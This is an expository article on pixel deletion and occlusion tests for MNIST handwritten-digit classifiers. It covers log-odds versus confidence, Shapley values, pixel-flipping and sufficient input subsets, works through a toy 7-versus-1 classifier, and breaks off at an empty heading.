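# Pixel deletion tests on handwritten digits, and the cues a classifier uses that people ignore

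## Digit images, classifiers and the claim under test

A pixel deletion test is an experiment on an image classifier, a program that labels what a picture shows. The experimenter overwrites some of the pixels, runs the classifier on the edited copy and compares the result with that for the original. If the label changes, or the classifier gives it a lower probability, the overwritten pixels apparently mattered to the answer. In the reverse experiment, the experimenter overwrites all but a few pixels and checks whether the label stays the same.

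Researchers have run many of these tests on handwritten digits, usually with neural networks as the classifiers. A neural network computes its answer through layers of weighted sums, and training sets the weights by fitting them to labelled examples. Some of the results look odd to a human reader because the label can depend on a small mark or a blank area. Whether such results show that the network uses cues that people ignore depends a good deal on how the images were produced, what the classifier's output means and exactly how the experimenter changed the pixels.

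### The MNIST images

Most deletion experiments on digits use MNIST, which Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had assembled by the summer of 1994 from handwriting samples at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has 60,000 images for training classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. Each image is a grid of 28×28 = 784 pixels, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. LeCun, Cortes and Burges's web page, *The MNIST Database*, gives 0 as background and 255 as ink, and describes the ink as black on white. Software usually draws 0 as black, however, so the digits mostly appear as light strokes on a dark background, and *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) describes the pixel values that way. Painting a pixel black in an MNIST image therefore means setting it to 0, the same value as blank paper.

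Half of the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. LeCun and colleagues included both groups in the training and test sets, with no writer appearing in both sets. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later traced the images back to their NIST originals. They found that the first 5,001 test images are the students', followed by very clean ones from only 48 Census employees. The official page wrongly describes the first half of the test set as the cleaner one. A slow deletion test run on only the first few hundred test images uses the students' messier handwriting.

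Before releasing the digits, LeCun and colleagues scaled each one to fit a box 20 pixels square, keeping its proportions. The scaling gave the black-and-white scans grey edges. They then positioned each digit in a 28×28 frame so that its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, lay in the middle. Deleting pixels can undo this centring. If an experimenter blanks the lower half of a 7's stem and leaves the rest in place, the centre of mass of the remaining ink is too high, and the original preparation would have moved the digit down.

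Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the centring that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Hardly anyone looking at the images would notice, yet training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the standard test images. They also found a faint periodic pattern inside thick strokes, left by a defect in the old scaling code. People don't need that pattern to read a digit, but its existence alone doesn't show that networks use it.

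Because all the digits are about the same size and in about the same place, a pixel at a given row and column means nearly the same thing from one image to the next. The blog post *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) fitted a one-pixel classifier at each position for every pair of digits and kept the pixel that did best on the training images. On new images, the best pixel for 0 against 1 gave 99 per cent accuracy. Presumably it lies near the centre, where a 1 has ink and a 0 has its hole. The hardest pair was 3 against 5, at 76 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

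The result is much stronger with all 784 pixels. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, found that one weight per pixel, plus a constant, can separate 38 of the 45 pairs of digits in the training set without a single mistake. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. The same 38 pairs remain separable when the test images are added. So there is a set of weights that sorts all 15,170 images of a 1 or a 7 correctly without representing strokes or corners. Those weights exist for the training and test images combined, but training on the 60,000 training images alone need not find weights that get every test image right. The result also doesn't extend to the full task, as no digit can be separated perfectly from the other nine taken together.

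### From pixels to a label

A digit classifier takes the 784 pixel values and computes ten scores, one for each digit. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products:

score for "7" = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

Here x₁ to x₇₈₄ are the pixel values and w₁ to w₇₈₄ are the weights for "7". Each of the other nine labels has its own weights and constant, so training sets 7,850 numbers in total. A neural network adds more layers between the pixels and the scores. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum, applies a simple non-linear function to it (such as replacing negative values with zero) and sends the result to the next layer.

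The usual last step turns the scores into probabilities. Writing s₀ to s₉ for the ten scores, the probability of "7" is

p₇ = exp(s₇) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

and the label is whichever digit has the largest probability. *Confidence* is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Half a digit, or a blank square, still gets ten probabilities, and one of them may be high.

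Confidence flattens out near 1, which makes the effect of a deletion harder to measure. *Log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels, avoid this problem. The denominators of the two probabilities cancel, leaving the difference between the two labels' scores: log(p₇/p₁) = s₇ − s₁.

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 9 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Its confidence in "7" is 0.992, and the log-odds of "7" against "1" are 5. A deletion that lowers the score for "7" by three points reduces the confidence to 0.866. If a neater 7 has a score of 15 for "7" and the same scores for the other digits, losing three points moves the confidence from 0.99998 to 0.9996, which looks like no effect at all. The log-odds fall by 3 in both cases. But log-odds compare only two labels, so the log-odds of "7" against "1" may not change when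 a deletion makes the image look like a 9.

The experiments repeatedly use two network designs. In a *fully connected* network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels, and the design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. A *convolutional* network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so one filter can detect a stroke end or an edge wherever it occurs. The first layer of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, has six 5×5 filters with one constant each, which makes 156 numbers to learn. A fully connected first layer with 300 units has 235,500. Convolutional networks commonly end in fully connected layers, though, so they can still learn that ink in a particular region counts for or against a digit.

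An experiment from 2019 brings out the contrast. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, so that each pixel moved to a new but fixed place, and trained networks on the result. To a person the scrambled digits are specks. The fully connected network got 98.6 per cent of the scrambled test images right, against 98.7 per cent for networks trained and tested on normal ones. The convolutional network dropped from 99.5 to 98.2 per cent, a clear loss, but one that still leaves it reading nearly everything. The pattern has held up since. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures that are meant to predict how well networks generalise, reports that scrambling left a fully connected network's error at about 3 per cent and raised that of ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, from roughly 1.4–2.5 to 4.1–6.0 per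 cent. (Guessing in that experiment gives an error near 50 per cent, so the task apparently had two classes and the percentages do not compare directly with Ivan's.)

MNIST therefore contains enough information for near-perfect classification without any shape a person would recognise. However, Ivan trained separate networks for the scrambled images. A network trained on ordinary digits may well use shape when it is available. The purpose of the deletion tests is to find out what such a network uses.

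### Deleting a pixel

*Deletion*, or blanking, means replacing the values of chosen pixels so that the classifier no longer receives the original ones. *Occlusion* means deleting a connected patch, as if something covered that part of the image. The *fill value* is whatever the experimenter writes into the deleted pixels: black, grey, the dataset average, random noise or a plausible reconstruction of the missing content.

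Deleted pixels need a fill value, because the network takes 784 numbers as input and no value means "missing". In MNIST images, filling with black erases a stroke but leaves an empty corner unchanged, because the pixels there are already zero. A test that fills with black can therefore never find an effect from deleting an empty area. Filling the corner with grey does change the image, but by adding faint ink.

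LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (2024) note in *MNIST Dataset* that the pixels at the outer edge of the frame do not vary from image to image. If a fully connected network takes the raw pixel values, the weights on those pixels always multiply zero, so they cannot affect the error and training on the digits does not adjust them. They keep their random starting values unless the training procedure shrinks all weights. When an experimenter fills the edge with grey or noise, these weights affect the network's output for the first time.

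### Why digits, and how far they go

Handwritten digits suit this work because MNIST is small and networks train on it with little compute. Anyone can check the images by eye, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says that humans recognise essentially all of them. An experimenter can also try every deletion of a given kind instead of sampling. A 5×5-pixel patch fits in 576 positions, so testing all of them on all 10,000 test images takes 5.76 million runs of the classifier, which is manageable for a small network. Deleting every possible pair of pixels takes 306,936 runs per image. Testing every combination of pixels is infeasible, however, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, a number with 237 digits.

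MNIST is convenient, but it stopped being a hard problem long ago. LeCun and colleagues list a linear classifier from 1998 with a test error of 12 per cent and LeNet-5, from the same year, with 0.95 per cent. By 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks had reached 0.23 per cent. The best published accuracy that Hajnal cites is 99.91 per cent, or nine mistakes in 10,000 images. Human error is usually put at about 0.2 per cent, but Keysers (2006), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, pointed out that this was an estimate and that nobody had determined the figure for the whole test set. He also showed test images in which 3 and 5, 4 and 9, or 8 and 9 are impossible to tell apart by sight, so for a few of the "mistakes" the image alone cannot settle the right answer.

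Scores this close to perfect no longer separate good designs from ordinary ones. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) notes that simple and complex models tend to do about equally well on MNIST. After decades of use, the standard test set also slightly overstates accuracy. When Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the original release had left out, VGG-11, a modern convolutional network, had an error of 0.37 per cent on the standard test set and 0.53 per cent on the recovered digits, although the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. MNIST is best used to check whether a deletion test supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. It does not measure what current systems can do, and a cue that a small digit network uses may have no counterpart in a large model that processes photographs.

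### The claim in four steps

Let C be a cue, meaning a set of pixels and their contents, whether ink or blank. The argument from a deletion test to a conclusion about the network is as follows.

1. Deleting C changes the network's output, or C alone preserves it.
2. So the network relied on C in the original image.
3. People shown the same image do not use C.
4. So the network trusts a cue that people ignore.

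"Relied on" and "trusts" mean that C, as it appeared in the original image, pushed the scores towards the label the network gave. They are shorthand and don't attribute any attitude to the network. The "or" in step 1 joins two different experiments. The first blanks part of a digit to find which pixels are necessary for the label, and the second keeps only a few pixels to find which are sufficient.

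Steps 1 to 3 can each go wrong. At step 1, the output may have changed because of what the experimenter put in place of the deleted pixels, rather than because C was gone. At step 2, the edited image may be so unlike the training images that the network's output for it is little evidence of how the network handled the original. At step 3, people may use C without being able to say so, or the experimenter may have guessed what people use without testing anyone.

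## Blanking part of a digit to find what the answer needs

Covering parts of an image one at a time is the most direct way to find out which parts a classifier needs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a convolutional network was locating the object in a scene or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square across three colour photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

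The ball was already in the picture before the face was hidden. Hiding the face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and because the probabilities add up to 1, other labels had to gain. The label that appears after a deletion therefore depends on both what was removed and what remains in the image.

### Drawing an occlusion map

On an MNIST digit the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note its score for the label it gives.
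2. Choose a patch size, such as 5×5 pixels, and write the fill value into the patch in the top left corner.
3. Run the classifier again and subtract the new score for that label from the old one.
4. Restore the original pixels, move the patch one pixel along, and repeat until it has covered every position.
5. Draw the differences as an image, with each one where the centre of the patch was.

The drawing is an *occlusion map*. As a formula,

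R(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch deleted)

where x is the image and f is the score for the original label, either its confidence or its log-odds against some other label. A large positive R means that the deletion cost the label a lot of support. A negative R means that the deletion helped, so the patch held something that counted against the label.

An occlusion map is one kind of *attribution map*, which gives each pixel a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the answer. Many other kinds use the network's internals. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the final score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Occlusion needs no access to the internals, so it is easy to apply to any classifier, but it is slow. Samek, Montavon and colleagues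 (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, timed occlusion and relevance propagation on photographs with a network called VGG-16. Occlusion produced 2.4 maps per second, even with large patches that moved 16 pixels at a time, while relevance propagation produced 204. The difference in speed hardly matters for MNIST, where the images and networks are small.

Patch size matters more. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the example of a bicycle, which people can still identify when any single pixel is missing but may not when a whole wheel is. Likewise, a map made with one-pixel patches can come out nearly flat even if the network needs every stroke of a digit, because the neighbours of each deleted pixel carry almost the same information. A large patch avoids this problem, but it may cover two cues at once, and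 then the experimenter can't tell which one mattered.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real networks have too many weights to check an occlusion map against the truth, so it helps to have a toy classifier whose workings are known. This one tells only "7" from "1", and it reads four groups of pixels. Its log-odds for "7" against "1" are

z = −2 + 3a + 3s + b − 6k

where a is the top bar of the 7, s is a faint speck, b is the stem and k is an area that is empty in a 7. Each letter is 1 if there is ink in that place and 0 if there is none. With only two labels, the confidence in "7" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The weights are invented so that the speck counts for as much as the bar, although no person would read a 7 by its speck.

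The test image has a bar, a speck and a stem, and nothing in the empty area, so a = s = b = 1 and k = 0. This gives z = 5 and a confidence of 0.993 in "7". Filling a group with black sets its letter to 0.

| Deleted (black fill) | Log-odds z | Confidence in "7" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 0.993 | 7 |
| bar | 2 | 0.881 | 7 |
| speck | 2 | 0.881 | 7 |
| stem | 4 | 0.982 | 7 |
| bar and stem | 1 | 0.731 | 7 |
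| speck and stem | 1 | 0.731 | 7 |
| bar and speck | −1 | 0.269 | 1 |

Deleting the empty area changes nothing, since it is black already. Other fill values would give a different table.

An experimenter who deleted one group of pixels at a time and looked only at the labels would conclude that the toy classifier needs none of the groups. Changes in confidence are more informative, but they distort how much each group matters relative to the others. Deleting the bar lowers confidence by 0.11 and deleting the stem lowers it by 0.011, so the bar appears to matter ten times as much. The change in log-odds is only three times as large for the bar, which matches the ratio of the weights.

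A cue's importance, when measured by confidence, also depends on what else is in the image. Deleting the speck lowers confidence by about 0.11 while the bar is in place, but by 0.61 once the bar is gone. In log-odds the drop is 3 both times, because the flattening happens only in the last step, which turns the sum into a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, therefore compute their attribution scores on the sums.

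### When either of two cues will do

*Necessary pixels* are pixels whose deletion changes the label or lowers the confidence below a set level. If the level is 0.9, the toy classifier's bar and speck are each necessary. If it is 0.85, neither is necessary alone, but the bar and stem are necessary as a pair. If only a change of label counts, the smallest necessary set is the bar and speck together. So a statement that some pixels are necessary is incomplete without the level and the fill value.

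Switching to log-odds removes the apparent redundancy in the toy classifier, which was only an effect of the scale. Some redundancy remains on any scale. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a tiny network whose output stays at 1 as long as at least one of its two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off either one doesn't change the output. The toy classifier behaves the same way if 6 × max(a, s) replaces 3a + 3s, so that either a bar or a speck is enough and having both adds nothing. The intact image still gives z = 5, and deleting both cues still gives z = −1. Deleting only the bar or only the speck leaves z at 5, so an occlusion map would be blank at both places.

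*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that this failure occurs because occlusion measures what a patch adds only when everything else is present, and not in any other combination. The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. The method starts from a blank image, restores the groups one by one, and records how much the output rises as each returns. A group's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the modified toy classifier, the bar raises the log-odds by 6 if it returns before the speck and by 0 if it returns after, so its Shapley value is 3. The speck also gets 3, so both groups now receive credit even though they are redundant.

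Shapley values also change the result for the original toy classifier if the experimenter measures confidence. The three single deletions lower confidence by about 0.24 in total, while blanking the whole image lowers it by 0.874, from 0.993 to 0.119. The Shapley values are 0.385 for the bar, 0.385 for the speck and 0.104 for the stem, which add up to 0.874.

Three groups have only eight combinations to work through. With 784 separate pixels, methods that rely on Shapley values have to sample or approximate.

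### Pixel-flipping

*Pixel-flipping* takes less computation than testing many combinations of pixels because it deletes them in a single order. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried it on MNIST in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The experimenter ranks the pixels with an attribution map, then deletes them from the highest rank down, one pixel (or 1 per cent) at a time, without restoring any, and records the output after each deletion. They then compare the resulting curve with one for the same image with the pixels deleted in random order. If the ranked curve falls faster, the attribution map has found pixels that matter more than average.

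For the toy classifier, an occlusion map in log-odds ranks the bar and the speck tied for first and the stem last. Deleting them in that order lowers the confidence from 0.993 to 0.881, 0.269 and then 0.119. Averaged over all possible orders, the confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.915, 0.577 and then 0.119. The first and last values are the same for every order, so a good ranking can be distinguished from a bad one only by the values in between.

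Bach and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 for blank paper to 1 for ink, and "flipped" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Flipping erases ink or adds it where there was none, so it can give a 3 the strokes that make it an 8. Their network was fully connected and 99.2 per cent accurate. Averaged over all ten digits, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the output for the true digit fall fast until another digit overtook it. Flipping pixels with scores near zero lowered it much more slowly. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, got a similar result on small colour photographs by replacing pixels with random colours. The score fell faster when they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first than when they went in random order or started with the lowest-ranked.

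The method is still in use. *MambaLIFT* (2026) scores attribution maps by the area between the highest-first and lowest-first curves, and repeats the test with a different fill because the results depend on the fill. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that even for a linear classifier, the ranking that gives the steepest fall changes with the fill value.

In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) report accuracies for a network that classifies all ten MNIST digits and gets 99.0 per cent of intact images right. They replaced deleted pixels with the dataset average. In one ranking, they deleted the pixels with the largest absolute gradients first.

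| Pixels deleted | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, largest gradients first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 69.3% |
| 30% | 92.8% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 25.2% |
| 70% | 42.7% | 18.8% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 14.0% |

Blanking a random tenth of the pixels lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, which is good evidence that neighbouring pixels are redundant and that much of the image is background. Blanking a well-chosen tenth lowers it by nearly 30 points. Subramanian and colleagues also rank pixels by gradient times pixel value, and report 56.7 per cent accuracy after blanking the first tenth. However, the whole column of results for this ranking is identical to the one for their separate 0-against-1 classifier, so it looks like a copying error.

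In their 0-against-1 tests, one classifier got only 22 per cent of the images right after they deleted the top-ranked 30 per cent of pixels by gradient times pixel value. Guessing would get about 50 per cent right, and losing information alone should not push accuracy below that, so the edited images were pushing the classifier towards the other digit. This may be partly because a 1 without the ink in its middle has a blank centre, as a 0 does.

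Digits look much more robust in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019). Removing the top 10 per cent of attributions left the label unchanged on 94 per cent of ordinary MNIST images, and removing the top 20 per cent did so on 81 per cent. Either the remaining pixels carried the same information or the ranking put the wrong pixels first; both could explain these figures. Comparing them with the results of Subramanian and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the networks and methods differ. A deletion that changes the label proves that the deleted pixels were necessary for that fill value, but an unchanged label proves only that those pixels were unnecessary, and another set of the same size may well be necessary.

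Comparing a method with random deletion can also mislead. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out pixels in photographs, random deletion changed the output about as much as several attribution methods did, because scattered black dots disrupt a network's output by themselves. They instead deleted the least important pixels first and looked for the method that changed the output least. Scattered black pixels do less damage on MNIST, where the background is normally black.

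A pixel ranking that does well on the deletion test may do poorly on the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and deletes the rest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two tests can put the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Pixel-flipping usually starts with the pixels that support the current label, without aiming for a particular new one. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues designed a more targeted test for their attribution method, DeepLIFT. The method compares each unit's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image, which for MNIST is blank. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2 per cent accuracy and tried to turn images of an 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing pixels.

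For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit, such as "3", from its score for "8". A high difference marks a pixel that supports "8" much more than it supports the target. They erased pixels from the highest difference down, stopping at 157 (20 per cent of the image), or earlier if no positive differences were left. Then they measured how far the log-odds had moved from "8" towards the target, over 1,000 test images. The limit is high because MNIST digits fit in a box of 400 pixels, so 157 is nearly two-fifths of the area where ink is likely to be. DeepLIFT gives blank pixels a score of zero because they match the reference, so with this method the test can only erase ink.

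A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately moved the log-odds further than the other methods that pass scores backwards through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the full one, so it should detect cues that a single gradient misses because the output has stopped responding to them. It did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, and Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that such saturation is not common on MNIST. If they are right, most of the redundancy in digits is probably of the kind that log-odds can reveal, though a comparison of two methods is indirect evidence.

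Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, repeated the 8-to-3 test on the same trained network, with 20 per cent of the pixels masked, and found that methods closer to Shapley values did better. They used only 20 images. Srinivas and Fleuret then ran it in 2019 on a different convolutional network, with these changes in log-odds:

| How the erased pixels were ranked | Change in log-odds towards "3" |
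|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 ± 21.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 |
| FullGrad without absolute value | 12.93 ± 18.20 |

FullGrad, their own method, combines the gradients for the pixels with scores for the units inside the network. Its standard version takes absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for "8" and evidence against it. The test depends on this distinction, so the version that keeps the signs does much better.

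A change of 12 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "3" against "8" by about 160,000, so any of these methods has a large effect on average. The figures after the ± are presumably standard deviations across images, and they are all larger than the averages. On many images the erasures must have changed the odds far less than the average suggests, and on some they may have moved the odds the wrong way. If Srinivas and Fleuret used about 1,000 images, as Shrikumar and colleagues did, the gap of about ten points between random erasure and the better methods is reliable, but the one-point gap between plain gradients and the best version of FullGrad could be due to chance. The ranking also changes between tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the least important MNIST pixels first, integrated gradients came out best and the standard FullGrad beat the version without absolute values.

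Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) object in *c-Eval* that the conversion test was introduced without detailed analysis and suits only small grey-scale images. Another limitation is that the average change in log-odds does not give the share of 8s that became 3s. A large change may not change the label. If an 8 starts with log-odds of 15 over "3", a change of 12 leaves it an 8. If the label does change, it may change to a third digit, since these log-odds compare only two.

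### Strokes a person would also erase

A person would turn an 8 into a 3 by rubbing out the left sides of its two loops. Attribution methods mostly mark the same area. *Hide&Seek* (2026) compared five methods on 3s and 8s, using classifiers with at least 99.1 per cent accuracy, and the methods picked out the left arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, show a map of a 3 that marks the middle bar and the missing strokes on the left, and say that it fits human intuition well. When Bach and colleagues flipped pixels to push a digit towards a chosen wrong label, the results looked plausible to a human observer. They also warned that digits make their method look better, because people and networks may learn more similar things about digits than about natural scenes.

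In these tests, a big drop after deletion is mostly a sign that the network needs what a person needs to read the digit. It doesn't show that the network uses nothing else. The conversion test reports one average per method, which doesn't show where the erased pixels were. If 140 of them lay on the left arcs and ten were stray marks, the average would not reveal it. In the toy classifier, a ranking that starts with the speck gives the same curve as one that starts with the bar.

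The top-ranked pixels are sometimes clearly not the ones a person would choose. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the pixels in a photograph of a dog. Deleting the top 10 per cent removed most of the network's score for the breed, yet the picture looked almost intact. They regard the edited photograph as an adversarial example, meaning an image whose content plainly does not match the network's output. Deleting pixels ranked by occlusion or relevance propagation did not have this effect. It is hard to call the deleted pixels a cue the network relied on, because integrated gradients ranks highly the pixels to which the output is very sensitive, and altering many of them together may disrupt the computation without removing anything the network normally uses.

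To look for a cue that people ignore, researchers could ask people to erase the strokes they would use to read the digit, then measure how much of the network's confidence in its answer remains. This would be a better comparison than random deletion, which shows only that a ranking is better than chance. Nobody did this in the MNIST conversion tests of 2017 and 2019. In the toy classifier, a person would erase the bar and the stem. The confidence in "7" would still be 0.731, compared with 0.119 for a blank image, and only the speck could account for the difference.

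## Keeping a few pixels to find what is enough for the answer

In the toy classifier, the speck alone kept the confidence in "7" at 0.731. The speck is an example of *sufficient pixels*, which keep the label the same, or keep the confidence above a set level, when all other pixels are deleted. A whole image is always sufficient for its own label, so finding a sufficient set is only interesting if the set is small.

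Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a sufficient set with nothing superfluous in it. Let f(x) be the classifier's confidence in the label, τ the level it has to reach, and x_S the image with the pixels in S intact and a fill value everywhere else. Then S is a sufficient input subset if

f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_T) < τ for every smaller set T inside S.

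Such a set is minimal, meaning that it contains no smaller sufficient set, but another sufficient set in the image may have fewer pixels. An image can hold several of these minimal sets, and Carter and colleagues look for a collection in which no two share a pixel. The collection is complete when the pixels outside it can no longer reach τ by themselves. Deleting the whole collection therefore brings the confidence below τ, so the collection is a necessary set at that level.

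### Searching backwards from the full image

Trying every set of pixels is impossible, so Carter and colleagues use a search that makes the best available deletion at each step.

1. For each pixel still in the image, run the classifier with that pixel deleted as well. Then permanently delete the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until no original pixels are left, and keep a list of the order in which they went.
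3. Starting from the fully deleted image, restore the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last survivor. Stop as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are a sufficient input subset.
4. Delete that subset from the original image. If the rest still reaches τ, search the rest in the same way. Otherwise stop.

Finding the first subset for a single MNIST image takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs of the classifier. The search measures each deletion with all the earlier ones still in place, whereas an occlusion map deletes each patch from an otherwise intact image. This makes the subsets smaller. On beer reviews, where the classifier predicted the aroma rating and the search deleted words, the median subset was 3.9 per cent of the text. When Carter and colleagues ranked the words by deleting them one at a time from the full review, they needed 5.1 per cent of the text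 to reach the same confidence, and with integrated gradients they needed 7.7 per cent.

The search also guarantees that deleting any single pixel from a subset takes the confidence below τ. When only the subset was left, the search deleted the least harmful pixel next, and even that took the confidence below τ. Deleting two or more pixels at once could still leave the confidence at or above τ.

Here is the search on the toy classifier's 7, with τ = 0.7 and black fill.

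| Deleted at this step | Groups left | Log-odds z | Confidence in "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | bar, speck, stem, empty area | 5 | 0.993 |
| empty area | bar, speck, stem | 5 | 0.993 |
| stem | bar, speck | 4 | 0.982 |
| bar | speck | 1 | 0.731 |
| speck | none | −2 | 0.119 |

The bar and the speck tie for the third deletion, and the table shows the case where the bar is deleted. Restoring the speck brings the confidence back to 0.731, which is above 0.7, so the speck is a sufficient input subset by itself. Without the speck, the original image still has a confidence of 0.881, and a new search on that image finds that the bar alone is also enough, again at 0.731. Removing the bar as well leaves the stem and the empty area, which give only 0.269, so the search ends with two subsets of one group each.

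The speck alone is enough for the classifier to answer "7", but deleting it from the intact image doesn't change the label because the bar still supports that answer.

The outcome depends on both τ and the label. At τ = 0.75, neither cue is enough alone, and the search returns the bar and speck together as one subset. A blank image gets a confidence of 0.881 in "1", so at τ = 0.7 the toy classifier needs no ink to answer "1". In such cases the method returns no subset, because the classifier gives the label by default, without evidence from the image.

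Whether a subset of pixels is enough also depends on what fills the rest of the image. If the speck stays and the other groups are black, z is 1. Adding ink to the normally empty area lowers z to −5 and the confidence in "7" to 0.007. The search shows that a subset is enough with one fill, but showing that it is enough whatever the other pixels contain takes a mathematical proof.

### Why the search has to run to the end

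A quicker method would be to stop deleting as soon as the confidence falls below τ and keep the pixels that were left just before. This works for the toy classifier, whose confidence never recovers once it starts to fall. It may not work for a neural network, whose confidence can fall and then rise again because the effect of one pixel depends on which others are present.

A small change to the toy classifier produces the problem. The stem now has two halves, and the log-odds of "7" are the same whether the stem is whole or missing, but half a stem lowers them by 1. An image with a speck and a whole stem has z = 1 and a confidence of 0.731. Deleting either half lowers the confidence to 0.5, and deleting the speck lowers it to 0.119. A search that stops at the first fall below 0.7 would therefore classify the speck and both halves as needed. If the search continues and deletes the other half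 too, the confidence returns to 0.731, which shows that the speck alone is enough.

Carter and colleagues show the same thing with an MNIST 9. Stopping at the first fall leaves a subset of pixels with a confidence of 0.700 in "9". The full search finds a much sparser subset, with a confidence of 0.704, that is easier to interpret as part of a 9.

### What was enough for two digit networks

For their MNIST experiment, Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network that classified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly and a fully connected one that classified 98.3 per cent correctly. They set τ to 0.7 and searched all the test images on which the network was at least that confident, which was nearly all of them. They replaced each deleted pixel with its average value over the dataset, so a fully deleted image is a grey blur in the middle of a black frame. They chose averages over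 zeros because they had found that zeros affect predictions more. A black pixel in the middle of the frame differs from its average value, so blank background can be part of a sufficient subset.

To see which patterns recurred, they grouped the subsets for each digit by the positions of their pixels. The distance between two subsets was

D = 2·E‖X₁ − X₂‖ − E‖X₁ − X₁′‖ − E‖X₂ − X₂′‖

where X₁ and X₁′ are pixels picked at random from one subset, X₂ and X₂′ are pixels picked from the other, and E stands for the average over such picks. The distance is zero if the two subsets cover the same positions. It is small if they are merely close, so a stroke and the same stroke shifted by one pixel fall into the same group.

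For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets fell into eight groups. Most were short connected strokes covering only a small part of the digit, and one group was parallel slanted lines. The fully connected network's subsets were pixels spread over the whole digit. When Carter and colleagues grouped the two networks' subsets for 4 together, most groups contained subsets from only one network. A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

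They concluded that the fully connected network relies more on the overall shape of the handwriting. This is possible, but a fully connected network did about as well on Ivan's scrambled digits, which have no recognisable shapes. We would also expect scattered pixels if the search simply collected the positions with the most favourable weights.

The subsets can help explain mistakes. Carter and colleagues took a 9 that the convolutional network labelled correctly and altered its pixels with a method that seeks the smallest change needed to produce a chosen wrong label. The network then confidently labelled it 4. A person looking at the altered image can't tell exactly what changed, but its sufficient subsets resemble those of ordinary 4s, so the alteration had added patterns typical of a 4. Carter and colleagues also show 5s that the network mistook for a 6 or a 0, along with the strokes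 that were enough for the wrong label.

Their broadest inference is that the convolutional network is more likely than the fully connected one to mistake other handwritten characters, such as letters, for a 4 if they share some of its strokes. They don't report testing such characters, which would check this directly. The pixel subsets are some evidence for it, since a fragment on a grey blur gets a confidence of 0.7 even though it isn't a 4. But a letter also has other strokes that may count against "4", as ink in the empty area counts against "7" in the toy classifier.

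### How strange are these strokes?

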